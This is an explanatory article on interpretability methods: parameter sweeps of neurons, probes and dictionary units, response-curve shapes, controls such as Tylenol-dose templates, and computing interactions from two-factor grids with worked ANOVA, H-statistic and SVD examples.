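# Parameter sweeps in interpretability: one-factor curves, two-factor heatmaps and the detection of interactions

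## What is a parameter sweep?

A parameter sweep is an experiment in which a researcher changes one property of a neural network's input in steps, keeps the rest fixed, and records how some quantity inside the network responds. Researchers use sweeps in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. If they vary two properties together, the measurements form a grid, and a heatmap of that grid can show whether the effect of one property depends on the other.

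A parameter sweep in interpretability varies only the input text or image. The network is already trained, and its weights stay fixed. The name can mislead because "parameter" in machine learning usually means a weight learned in training, and engineers often use "sweep" to mean training a model repeatedly under different settings.

### What the researcher measures

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's list. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. A feature is a quantity inside the model that researchers interpret as representing something, such as heat, fear or the length of a line. Its activation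 is a single number that measures how strongly it responds to a given input.

The simplest feature to sweep is a neuron, a unit built into the network that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists neurons by layer and number, and describes neuron 1694 of layer 16 as responding to the word "hot" and its variants. Other neurons in the list are harder to label. For example, neuron 6103 of layer 27 responds to the token "to" in certain contexts.

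A residual-stream vector x is a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A probe v is a direction in that space that may correspond to a concept. The probe's activation is the projection of x onto v, calculated as v · x, the sum of the products vᵢxᵢ. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built probes for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, averaged the residual stream over the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. For "afraid", the result is a direction that distinguishes the fearful stories from the rest. Because content unrelated to emotion sometimes changed the activations, they also removed the directions along which emotionally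 neutral text varied most.

Researchers can also sweep a unit of a sparse dictionary. The dictionary is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers hope that each unit will then represent one recognisable thing. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same activations it reads, while a transcoder reads the input to part of the network and reconstructs that part's output. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used a related kind of dictionary, with 10 million units, on the older model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each unit reads the residual stream as a probe does, but its activation is zero below a threshold.

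The choice among these affects what a sweep looks like. Gurnee and colleagues studied how the model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. A single linear probe, fitted after the first layer, predicted that number with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Ten dictionary units each covered part of the range, with one active from roughly 35 to 55 characters and another from roughly 45 to 65, and the averaged activations traced a twisting curve through six dimensions rather than a straight line. A smoothly rising probe reading is therefore fairly weak evidence about how a model represents a quantity.

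The choice of where to read a probe also matters, because its value can vary across the prompt's tokens and the model's layers. Sofroniew and colleagues took many of their readings at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, on the colon after "Assistant", which is the last token before the model's reply. They chose the colon because, across eight test prompts, probe values there correlated at 0.87 with the values on the reply that followed, compared with 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message.

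Another of their examples shows how the result depends on the layer. Two prompts said that things had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described a couple's anniversary party in identical words. At the word that differed, the gap in the "happy" probe was largest in the early layers. Over the shared words about the party, the early layers showed hardly any gap, while the late layers kept a substantial one. Someone who had swept the differing word and read an early layer a few words later would have seen an almost flat line, and might have concluded that the feature does not depend on the state of the marriage.

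### From one slot to a grid

A template is a fixed text with slots, such as "The patient is {age} years old and took {dose} mg of paracetamol this morning." Each property that the experimenter varies is a factor, and the values it takes are its levels. In this example, the factors are age, with levels of 3, 8, 15 and 30 years, and dose, with levels of 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 4,000 mg.

For a sweep, the researcher fixes the age at 30, runs the prompt at each of the five doses, and plots the activations against dose. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with a one-slot template about Tylenol, an American brand of the same drug. For a grid, the researcher runs all 20 combinations of age and dose. A heatmap shows each combination, called a cell, as a square coloured by its activation, with ages down one side and doses along the other.

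Even a large grid covers very little of what a feature could respond to. The blog post *Understanding neurons using response geometry* explains this with images. A picture of only 10 by 10 pixels is a point in a 100-dimensional space, and nobody can measure a neuron's response over all of it. But one can take a flat slice, place a grid of points on it and colour each point by the response. A slice in another direction may show another pattern. The paracetamol template is also a slice, through the much larger set of things a person might write about a patient and a drug.

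The reason to run a grid is that the factors may interact. The example below uses invented responses from a probe for danger, with two levels of each factor.

| | 100 mg | 1,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years old | weak | weak |
| 3 years old | weak | strong |

The larger dose is an ordinary one for the adult, so the increase hardly changes the response, but the same increase changes the small child's response a great deal. The effect of the first factor, dose, therefore depends on the second, age, and this dependence is called an interaction. It is symmetric, so the effect of age also depends on the dose.

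Two factors can both affect a reading without interacting, which is easy to mistake for an interaction. Suppose the probe's reading were higher for the child at both doses, and the larger dose raised it by the same amount in both rows. The child on 1,000 mg would still have the highest reading in the table, but there would be no interaction. Such a grid is additive, meaning each cell is the sum of a contribution from its row and a contribution from its column. Words like "weak" and "strong" are too coarse to distinguish additive grids from interactions reliably, so the later steps of the method need numbers.

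### Why the most activating texts are not enough

An easier way to find out what a feature responds to is to run a large collection of documents through the model, sort them by activation and read the ones at the top. Sofroniew and colleagues did this first and found that their emotion probes gave high readings on passages that illustrate the right emotion. They then used templates with numbers in them to check that the probes respond to the meaning of a text rather than its surface features.

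The top texts differ from ordinary texts in many ways at once. A frightening passage, for example, is likely to contain a threat and words such as "panic", and may have shorter sentences. Similarly, if a neuron in a vision model responds most to pictures of clocks, those pictures alone don't show whether it detects clocks or curved edges. A template separates such properties because two prompts that differ in one number differ in little else.

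Sorting by activation also selects the extremes. The fifty strongest examples show what a very strong response looks like, but not where the response begins, whether it grows gradually or jumps, or what a moderate value means.

The problem is worse for interactions, because the necessary combinations seldom occur in natural text. In ordinary writing about medicines, small children take small doses and adults take larger ones, so the cell for a three-year-old on 1,000 mg would be almost empty in any natural collection of text. The whole comparison depends on that cell, and an experimenter can fill it by writing the sentence directly.

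A middle course is possible when texts can be labelled automatically. Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, replaced its line breaks with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged each unit's activation over all tokens with the same character count. The rest of the text varied, and the averaging was meant to cancel its influence. This takes far more text than a template does but makes the result less dependent on one choice of wording.

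### Tuning curves and factorial experiments

One-factor sweeps come from the physiology of vision. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light into the eye. For one cell, they rotated a narrow slit of light, one degree by eight, step by step about the centre of the region to which the cell responded. A horizontal slit had no effect. As the slit approached the vertical, responses appeared and rose rapidly to a maximum. They studied forty-five cells thoroughly, spending between two and nine hours on each.

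A tuning curve plots a neuron's average firing rate against a property of the stimulus. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, call it the standard tool for characterising sensory neurons, and researchers now use the term for language models too. Gurnee and colleagues apply it to their character-count units, which they compare to place cells, neurons in mammals that fire at particular locations. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured number tuning in the neurons of 17 language models. They compared the curves for numbers written as digits with those for the same numbers spelled out, to see whether the neurons respond to the quantity or just the digit token.

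Physiologists disagree about how to read such a curve. The common reading is that the neuron represents the stimulus at the peak. But the curve is flat there, so a small change in the stimulus barely changes the response, and neighbouring stimuli are easiest to tell apart on the slopes. Butts and Goldman calculated that both views can be right, depending on how noisy the neuron is. For a typical bell-shaped curve with little noise, the neuron best encoded stimuli 37 degrees to either side of the peak; with four times the noise, it best encoded the stimulus at the peak itself. Similarly, labelling a feature by its top texts describes only the peak of its curve, and seeing the slopes requires a sweep.

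The grid also comes from agricultural experiments. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace experiments of this type back to the 1840s at Rothamsted, an English research station, though the theory came much later. Ronald Fisher, a statistician at Rothamsted, published *The arrangement of field experiments* in 1926, which he called his first attempt to set out the rational principles of field trials. His textbook *The Design of Experiments* (1937), first published in 1935, has a chapter on factorial design. His colleague Frank Yates (1937), in *The design and analysis of factorial experiments*, defined factorial experiments as those that include all combinations of several sets of treatments or "factors", which is also the definition of a grid.

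Fisher argued against the advice to vary one thing at a time. In a passage that Walwyn and colleagues quote, he wrote that a series of single-factor experiments throws "no light whatever" on possible interactions between the ingredients. The only way to find an interaction between A and B is to test A both with B and without it. Fisher also argued that a conclusion has a "wider inductive basis" if the experimenter has varied the other conditions than if they stayed constant, which applies to single sweeps too. For example, a dose sweep with the age fixed at 30 may give a clean result that holds only for thirty-year-olds.

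Walwyn and colleagues describe a tradition in medicine, which they date to 1978, of using a grid to test two treatments on one set of patients, on the assumption that the treatments do not interact. In one such trial, 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks received aspirin, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both or neither, and the effects on deaths looked additive. Researchers who study neural networks are more often interested in the interaction itself, so their purpose is closer to the older one that Fisher and Yates had in mind.

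"Interaction" has a narrower meaning in statistics than in everyday use. Hubel and Wiesel wrote that the excitatory and inhibitory areas of a cell's field "interacted", because light on both gave a weaker response than light on either alone. But two opposite effects can cancel simply by adding together, so that observation by itself would not be an interaction in Fisher and Yates's sense.

### Response and use

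A sweep shows whether a feature's activation rises steadily, peaks in the middle, jumps at a threshold or stays flat as one factor moves through its levels. A grid also shows whether the effects of two factors add together. Neither experiment can establish on its own that the model uses the feature. Wu and colleagues point out that a model may not rely on a variable that can be decoded from its activations. When they forced a single neuron that was highly selective for a concept to stay active, the model's output got worse and the concept did not appear in it. To find out what a feature does, a researcher has to change the activation itself, as they did, and observe the effect on the output.

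## What does a one-factor sweep show about a feature?

The dose sweep by Sofroniew and colleagues is a good example because the experiment is simple, another researcher has repeated it on an open model, and the conclusion drawn from it goes somewhat further than a rising curve can support.

### The Tylenol sweep on Claude Sonnet 4.5

The emotion probes came from 205,200 stories, 12 on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it, so the "afraid" probe is unlikely to be just a detector for the word "afraid". The averages start at the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The researchers also corrected for neutral text by removing enough directions to cover half of its variation, but their main findings held without this step.

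For the sweep they used the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", presented it as a user's message, and varied X between safe and dangerous doses. They measured the response at the colon before the model's reply. The measure was cosine similarity, which is the projection of the activation vector x onto the probe v, divided by the lengths of both:

cos(x, v) = (v · x) / (|v| |x|)

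Sofroniew and colleagues ran six templates, each varying one quantity, and plotted the responses of four emotion probes: afraid, happy, sad and calm. In one template, as a drug dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" probe responded more and more strongly and the "calm" probe less. In another, "afraid" also rose with the number of hours someone had gone without food.

All these cosines lay between roughly −0.08 and 0.08. A change of several hundredths can still be a real response, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a small language model, typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

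Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the probes track the meaning of the prompt, not its surface words or numbers. This is well supported for words, since the wording hardly changes within a template. It is harder to establish for numbers, because a more dangerous dose is also a larger number, with different digits, that people write less often.

They also compared two doses across the model's layers. In this prompt, the user says they just took either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, feel great and have no more pain, and asks for help getting more. The two versions differ in one digit. At that digit, the early layers showed no clear systematic difference. In later layers, the "terrified" probe was higher for 8,000 mg, and this gap peaked sharply at the colon before the reply.

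This counts against the idea that the probe simply responds to the digit "8", because such a response should already appear at the digit in the early layers. It is weaker evidence against a response to the size of the number, because the model has to combine "8" with the zeros after it before it can represent 8,000, and that could also take several layers. The model also could not have recognised an overdose at the digit, since it processes text from left to right and the word "Tylenol" comes later, so the readings on the identical words that follow are more informative. The comparison does rule out the possibility that the probe follows the user's stated mood, which is cheerful in both versions.

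### A repetition on Llama 3.1 8B

In the self-published *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The reproduction used the same number of stories and emotions as the original, and read the probes at layer 21 of 32. Six templates and four emotions gave 24 curves. Hong predicted the direction of each curve in advance, and 19 matched the prediction.

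Hong also computed a Spearman correlation for each curve. This statistic compares the ranking of the doses with the ranking of the readings, and it equals 1 whenever the readings rise at every step, even if they rise by different amounts. It was above 0.7 or below −0.7 in 20 of the 24 curves. Since only 19 curves went in the expected direction, at least one of those 20 must have gone in the wrong direction.

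The count of 24 also overstates the evidence, which is closer to six independent results, one per template. All four probes in a template respond to the same prompts, and "afraid" and "calm" will tend to move in opposite directions, so a success on one probe makes success on the others more likely.

Hong labels the vertical axis "cosine similarity", but the values run from −1.5 to 2.0, and a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. Hong attributes the wide range to differences in the length of the models' activation vectors, but a cosine doesn't depend on length. The plots presumably show a projection, which does. A projection always has the same sign as the cosine, but the two can rank the doses differently if the length of the activation vector changes with the dose.

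Even so, the reproduction makes it likely that the rising curve for "afraid" is not unique to Claude. It provides little evidence about why the curve rises, because it reused the original templates, which may confound danger with number.

Whether a repeated sweep gives the same curve also depends on how stable the probe is. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) built probes for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts by subtracting the average activation on stories about one concept from the average on stories about the other. With eight stories on each side, a probe already separated new stories quite well. But two probes built for the same pair from different sets of eight stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, so a sweep could easily give different curves for the two. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine was above 0.9.

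### Shapes of response curves

Most sweeps give a curve that resembles one of the shapes below, at least roughly.

| Shape | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | The feature does not depend on the factor | Whether it responds outside the tested range, or at another token or layer |
| Monotone: rises (or falls) throughout | The activation puts the levels in order | Whether it follows the factor or something that grows with it |
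| Threshold: flat, then a jump | The feature separates two classes, such as safe and dangerous doses | Whether the jump comes from the network's earlier computation or from the unit's own cutoff |
| Saturating: rises, then levels off | Beyond some level, more of the factor makes no difference | Whether a wider range or another axis would show a further rise |
| Peaked | The feature prefers one value or range | Which features respond to the rest of the range |
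| Periodic: rises and falls repeatedly | The feature depends on something that recurs, such as the last digit | The true period, if the levels are far apart |

A dictionary unit or a neuron often computes max(0, p − θ), where p is a weighted sum of its inputs and θ is a threshold. Suppose p is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at five successive doses and θ is 3. The unit's activations are then 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The weighted sum rises by the same amount at every step, but the flat start of the activation curve seems to suggest that the model treats the first three doses alike. Plotting p itself shows the steady rise. A linear probe has no threshold, so a jump in its curve is better evidence that the network's earlier computation jumps.

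A fall after a peak can also mean that another unit has become active. This happened in the line-length study by Gurnee and colleagues, where each dictionary unit covered only part of the range. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a similar known fault with categories, called feature absorption, in which a unit for mathematics stays at zero on a text about algebra because a more specific unit for algebra responds instead. Similarly, a unit for risky doses might fall back to zero at 8,000 mg, where a unit for overdoses responds. A researcher who plotted only the first unit might conclude that the model represents the largest dose as harmless.

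### How the spacing of levels changes the shape

Words such as "saturating" describe the plot as much as the feature. The table gives invented readings from two probes, with the dose doubling at each step.

| Dose (mg) | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Probe B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Probe A's reading rises by 1 each time the dose doubles, so it equals log₂(dose/500). Probe B's reading is the dose divided by 2,000. On a linear axis, B is a straight line and A seems to saturate, because the first rise of 1 takes 500 mg and the last takes 4,000 mg. On a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling the same width, A is the straight line. B looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply, which a reader might call a threshold. Plotting software that treats the levels as categories and spaces them evenly has the same effect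 here, but doesn't label the axis as logarithmic.

Stretching or squeezing the dose axis cannot turn a rise into a fall, or add or remove a peak. "The reading rises with dose" therefore describes both probes however the axis is scaled, but a claim that "the reading levels off" should state the scale used.

The choice of levels matters more than the choice of axis, because no axis can recover what happens between levels. The usual maximum for a healthy adult is 4,000 mg a day. Going from 500 to 8,000 mg in steps of 500 puts eight of the 16 runs above that maximum, while doubling from 500 to 8,000 mg puts only one of five there. If a probe's reading jumped at 5,000 mg, the doubling series would show a rise somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 mg, and the line drawn between those two points would make the jump look gradual. It is sensible to start with a few levels on a logarithmic scale and then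 add more wherever the reading changes.

An evenly spaced sweep can hide or distort a periodic response. If the levels are multiples of 500, they all end in zero, so a feature that responds only to the last digit gives a flat line. If the levels are 0, 9, 18, 27 and so on, their last digits run 0, 9, 8, 7, and a response that repeats every 10 numbers appears as a slow wave that repeats every 90. Using uneven levels or a short run of consecutive numbers reveals both errors.

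### Flat curves from dictionary units

A flat line does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the information. In *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, Balogh (2026) trained dictionaries on three small models, compared pairs of sentences that differed in one way, and measured how much the vector of dictionary activations changed relative to its length. Of six kinds of change, including typing errors and synonyms, swapping a number had the smallest effect in every model, changing the vector by 2% in GPT-2, 9% in Gemma 2 and 11% in Qwen 2.5. Negating the sentence changed it by 7%, 34% and 38%, respectively.

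Yet a linear probe could read the dose from those activations without error, with an AUROC of 1.00 in all three models. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A researcher who measured a single unit across doses might find almost no response, even though the dictionary as a whole preserved the dose.

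Dictionary units also miss texts that should activate them. Tian and colleagues define a unit's sensitivity as the probability that it responds to texts similar to those that already activate it. For each unit, they collected 15 activating passages, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the ten activated the unit. They did not give the model a description of the unit, because a poor description would have made a good unit look unreliable.

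In a dictionary of about a million units for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested units scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, meaning an automated test found their activating texts easy to characterise. Of these, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. People rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a unit as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so the failures were mostly due to the units rather than the passages. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 for a million units compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for 65,000.

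These averages probably make the dictionaries look better than they are, because Tian and colleagues left out rare units and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 79% of the units at the largest size.

An average of 0.86 means that a unit stays at zero on about one relevant text in seven, so a gap at 2,000 mg in an otherwise steady curve may come only from the wording of that sentence. Running each level in several paraphrases can check this, because a real gap should appear in most of them. Probes built from averages have no cutoff, so they don't produce such gaps, though their readings still vary with the wording.

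### Danger, or just a larger number?

If the curve for "afraid" rises smoothly from 500 to 8,000 mg, the model may be representing the danger to the user. But the probe may instead be responding to large numbers in general, to particular digits or tokens, or to anything out of the ordinary.

One way to test whether a probe tracks number size is to use a template in which a larger number is good news, such as "I have {X} dollars left to last me until Friday". As X grows, the probe's reading should fall if it tracks danger or worry, but rise, as it did for Tylenol, if it tracks size. A second test uses a harmless unit, as in "I just walked {X} steps with my back pain". X can take the same values here, and a danger probe's reading should stay nearly flat across most of them.

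A researcher with many probes should not simply plot the ones that rise most with the drug and least with the steps. Scherbakov and colleagues built 1,036 probes, and among that many, some would show a sizeable gap by luck. Choosing the probes on one set of templates and plotting them on another addresses this problem. The probes that Scherbakov and colleagues built also measure a concept against its opposite, so a rising curve could reflect more of the concept or less of its opposite.

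The digits themselves are a serious alternative explanation. Balogh attributes the dose probe's perfect performance to the digit appearing directly in the text, where any linear readout can find it. Recovering the dose is therefore not evidence that the model understands doses. Any other probe that points partly in the same direction, including one labelled "afraid", can pick up the same information.

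Changing the unit helps show whether a danger probe responds to the dose or to the digits. The probe should give similar readings for "8 g" and "8,000 mg", which are the same overdose, and for "0.5 g" and "500 mg", which are the same ordinary dose. Comparing "8 g" with "500 mg" also helps separate the dose from the size of the number, because the much larger dose has the smaller number. Spelling the numbers out ("eight thousand") is a further check, but it also changes the number of tokens, which can itself affect the reading.

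In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) found direct evidence that emotion probes can respond to numerals. Hollowell rebuilt the 171 probes on Gemma 2 27B and ran 47,274 documents through the model to find the token at which each probe peaked. For 36 of the probes, that token was a bare numeral. These numerals came from a chat dataset that replaces people's names with placeholders such as "NAME_1", and the probes peaked on the "1". Eight of the ten probes in the joy family peaked on the same numeral in the same document.

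Of the 171 probes, 90 peaked on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". This is partly how extreme readings behave in general, since those of 200 random directions fell on such tokens 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion probes. The passages around the peaks mostly fit the emotion, and in "NAME_1 was overjoyed" the numeral is part of the placeholder for the joyful person's name. Sentiment information may collect at such positions, or the probe may peak there just because the placeholder is an odd token.

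Hollowell did not run the dose sweep, and the finding undermines the sweep less than it might seem to. Every prompt in the Tylenol series contains a number, so a fixed response to numerals would raise the whole curve without changing its slope. Reading the probe at the colon rather than on the number should also help. A probe that responds more to some numerals than to others could distort the slope, and the change of unit is the way to detect that.

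Unusualness is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from danger, since the danger of taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol is also why people rarely write about it. But some unusual doses are harmless, such as 3 mg or 1,037 mg. If the probe tracks unusualness, its reading should be high at both ends of the range and the curve should be U-shaped. A researcher can also measure how unexpected a number is from the probability a language model assigns to its tokens, then compare safe and dangerous prompts that were equally unexpected to the model.

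The strictest control keeps the drug and the number the same and changes only the time. "I took 8,000 mg of Tylenol this morning" describes an emergency, while "I took 8,000 mg of Tylenol over the last four days" describes 2,000 mg a day, which is within the usual limit for an adult. The time phrase might itself affect the probe, so both versions also need a run at 500 mg, where neither is dangerous. If the probe tracks danger, raising the dose from 500 to 8,000 mg should change the reading much more in the "this morning" version than in the other. Testing this takes at least four prompts arranged as a grid, because the prediction is about how the effect of dose depends on a second factor.

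## How is an interaction computed from a two-factor grid?

The smallest grid that can show an interaction has four prompts, which here combine two doses of Tylenol with two time spans. Suppose a danger probe gives the readings below. All readings in this worked example are invented.

| | Taken over 1 day | Taken over 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 2 | 0 |
| 8 g | 10 | 4 |

Increasing the dose from 1 g to 8 g raises the reading by 8 if the person took the drug over one day, but only by 4 if they took it over four. The interaction is the difference between these two increases, 8 − 4 = 4. Working along the rows gives the same answer, since shortening the time from four days to one adds 2 at 1 g and 6 at 8 g, and 6 − 2 = 4.

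Write y(a, b) for the activation at dose a and duration b. For two doses a and a′ and two durations b and b′, the difference of differences is

I = y(a, b) − y(a′, b) − y(a, b′) + y(a′, b′)

An additive grid has the form

y(a, b) = m + r(a) + c(b)

where m is a constant, r(a) depends only on the dose and c(b) only on the duration. Substituting this into the formula for I makes every term cancel, so an additive grid has no interaction. The converse also holds. Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter (2026), in *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions*, a study of whether generative models can predict how drugs or genes combine, note that this contrast is zero everywhere only if the grid is additive.

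Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, warn that a statistical interaction need not involve any biological synergy or antagonism. Likewise, a nonzero I describes how four readings from a network relate to each other, and the network may have no single unit that combines dose with time.

### A 3 × 3 grid worked by hand

With more levels there are many differences of differences, so it is easier to fit the best additive grid and look at what remains. Here is the example again with a middle dose and a middle duration added.

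| | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 g | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 g | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Column mean | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The nine readings add up to 36, so the grand mean m is 4. Subtracting m from the row means gives the main effects of dose, which are −3, 0 and 3. Subtracting it from the column means gives the main effects of duration, which are 2, 0 and −2. The additive prediction for 8 g over one day is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The reading is 10, which leaves a residual of 1. The next table splits every reading into its additive prediction and its residual.

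| | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 2 = 3 − 1 | 1 = 1 + 0 | 0 = −1 + 1 |
| 4 g | 6 = 6 + 0 | 4 = 4 + 0 | 2 = 2 + 0 |
| 8 g | 10 = 9 + 1 | 7 = 7 + 0 | 4 = 5 − 1 |

The residuals add up to zero along every row and column, which is a useful check on the arithmetic. In a real grid, they also contain noise, which only repeated runs can separate from the interaction.

Sums of squares measure how much each part contributes to the variation in the grid. Each row effect applies to three cells, so dose contributes 3 × (9 + 0 + 9) = 54. Duration contributes 3 × (4 + 0 + 4) = 24, and the four nonzero residuals contribute 4. The total, 82, equals the sum of the squared deviations of the nine readings from their mean of 4. The interaction therefore accounts for 4/82, or about 5%, of the variation.

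### Reference cells and averages

The first calculation in this section gave an interaction of 4 for 8 g over one day, but the residual in the same cell is 1. Both numbers are correct because they measure different things.

The 4 compares the cell with a reference cell, 1 g over four days, which is the mildest condition in the grid. Applying the formula for I with that reference throughout gives this table:

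| | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 g | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 g | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The residual of 1 compares the cell with the whole grid. Gijsen and colleagues point out that the mean-centred interaction is the average of the contrast over all possible reference cells. For 8 g over one day, the nine references give 4, 2, 2, 1 and five zeros, which average to 1. Mean-centring doesn't lose anything, because the corner residuals still give 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 1 = 4.

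A reference cell makes sense where there is a natural baseline. Gijsen and colleagues use untreated cells as the reference when studying the effects of switching on two genes, and mean-centring for continuous quantities with no obvious baseline. One drawback of a reference cell is that an error in it affects every interaction calculated from it. If the reading for 1 g over four days were 1 too high, all four nonzero entries in the table above would rise by 1, while no mean-centred residual would change by more than 4/9.

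The choice of reference can even reverse the interaction's sign. With 8 g over four days as the reference, the interaction for 1 g over one day is 2 − 0 − 10 + 4 = −4. A claim that two factors "interact positively" in a cell therefore means little unless the researcher states the coding and any reference used.

### What the 5% measures

Classical analysis of variance (ANOVA) splits a table into row effects, column effects and a remainder. Functional ANOVA extends this to functions of any number of inputs, writing each function as a constant plus a function of each input, a function of each pair of inputs, and so on. *The SKIM-FA Kernel* (2021) notes that functional ANOVA reduces to the classical version when the inputs are categorical, so the calculation above is a functional ANOVA with equal weight on every cell.

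Unless each row and column of the interaction table averages to zero, effects can move freely between it and the main-effect tables. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the logical operations AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR, which gives 1 if at least one is. After mean-centring, AND and OR have identical main effects, and their interactions are the same checkerboard of 0.25 and −0.25 with the signs reversed, although they look like different kinds of interaction.

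The AND table also shows why a small percentage shouldn't be dismissed. Its total sum of squares is 0.75 and its interaction contributes 0.25, so a unit that responds only when two conditions hold together has just a third of its variation in the interaction. The interaction's share also depends on the size of the grid, which makes percentages from grids of different sizes hard to compare. If one cell of an n × n grid is active and all the others are zero, the share is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 50% for a 3 × 3 grid and 82% for a 10 × 10 grid.

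The computed interaction also depends on the weights used in the averages. Lengerich and colleagues argue that one can understand effects only together with a distribution of the data. If 1 g and four days get more weight than the other levels, the residual for 8 g over one day moves from 1 towards the reference-cell value of 4. The 5% is for a grid that weights all nine prompts equally, and it would probably change if the weights followed how often people write such sentences.

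Researchers who study predictive models often report the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced to test whether two inputs interact:

H² = Σ [F(a, b) − F(a) − F(b)]² / Σ F(a, b)²

Here F(a, b) is the model's average output with the two inputs fixed and everything else varying as it does in the data. F(a) and F(b) are the corresponding averages with one input fixed, and all three are shifted to have mean zero. On the worked grid, F(a, b) is the reading minus 4, and F(a) and F(b) are the main effects. H² is therefore 4/82 again, or about 0.05, while H is about 0.22, so it matters which one a researcher reports.

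H² is a share of the variation that one pair of inputs produces, which may be tiny. In a simulation in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), H failed to reveal the one true interaction and was highest for two pairs of irrelevant inputs. This is probably because the denominator for an irrelevant pair is close to zero, so small errors in the fitted model become a large fraction of it. Friedman and Popescu recommend testing only inputs that matter to the model, or dividing by the variation of the whole model instead. A probe that barely responds to either factor carries the same risk, so the residuals are worth reporting in activation units beside the percentage.

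Studies of language models also differ in the total they divide the interaction by. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tests whether task and token have additive effects on a network's internal activations, and divides by the variation between cells only. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests whether the probability of a correct answer splits into a part for the fact and a part for the task, and divides by a total that includes variation among paraphrases within a cell. In the second study, the interaction reached 41% of the variance of the unnormalised probabilities in the final model. That share would have been larger if the total had left out the paraphrase variation.

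### Grids that multiply

Some factors combine by multiplication, so that y(a, b) = f(a) g(b) and every row of the grid is a multiple of every other row. The difference of differences is then [f(a) − f(a′)] × [g(b) − g(b′)]. This is nonzero whenever both factors have an effect, so the grid contains an interaction in the additive sense, even though multiplying the factors is as simple a rule as adding them.

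Fields define "no interaction" differently. Pharmacologists often use Bliss independence, which predicts the fraction of cells that survive two drugs together by multiplying the fractions that survive each drug alone. If one drug kills 60% of cells and another kills 50%, addition predicts that 110% die, which is impossible, while Bliss independence predicts that 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% survive. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2 and the two together by 43.1. Additive effects would have given 30.9 and multiplicative effects 221.3. The observed joint risk was therefore far below the multiplicative expectation and a little above the additive one, though the excess over the additive figure was not statistically significant.

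The test for a multiplicative grid uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any table as a sum of product tables, each a column of numbers times a row of numbers. These are ordered so that the first is the best approximation by a single product. The singular values measure the sizes of the product tables. If only the first singular value is nonzero, the original table has rank one and is exactly multiplicative.

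The worked grid has singular values of about 15.01, 0.80 and 0, so it is nearly but not exactly multiplicative. The best multiplicative grid leaves a squared error of 0.64, whereas the best additive grid leaves 4. The comparison is fair because each model fits the nine cells with five free parameters.

Without mean-centring, the sum of squares is 226, and most of it comes from the grand mean. The first product table accounts for 99.7% of this sum, but the additive model accounts for 98.2%, so reporting only the first figure would be misleading. Additive grids usually have rank two, so a second nonzero singular value is not evidence of an interaction.

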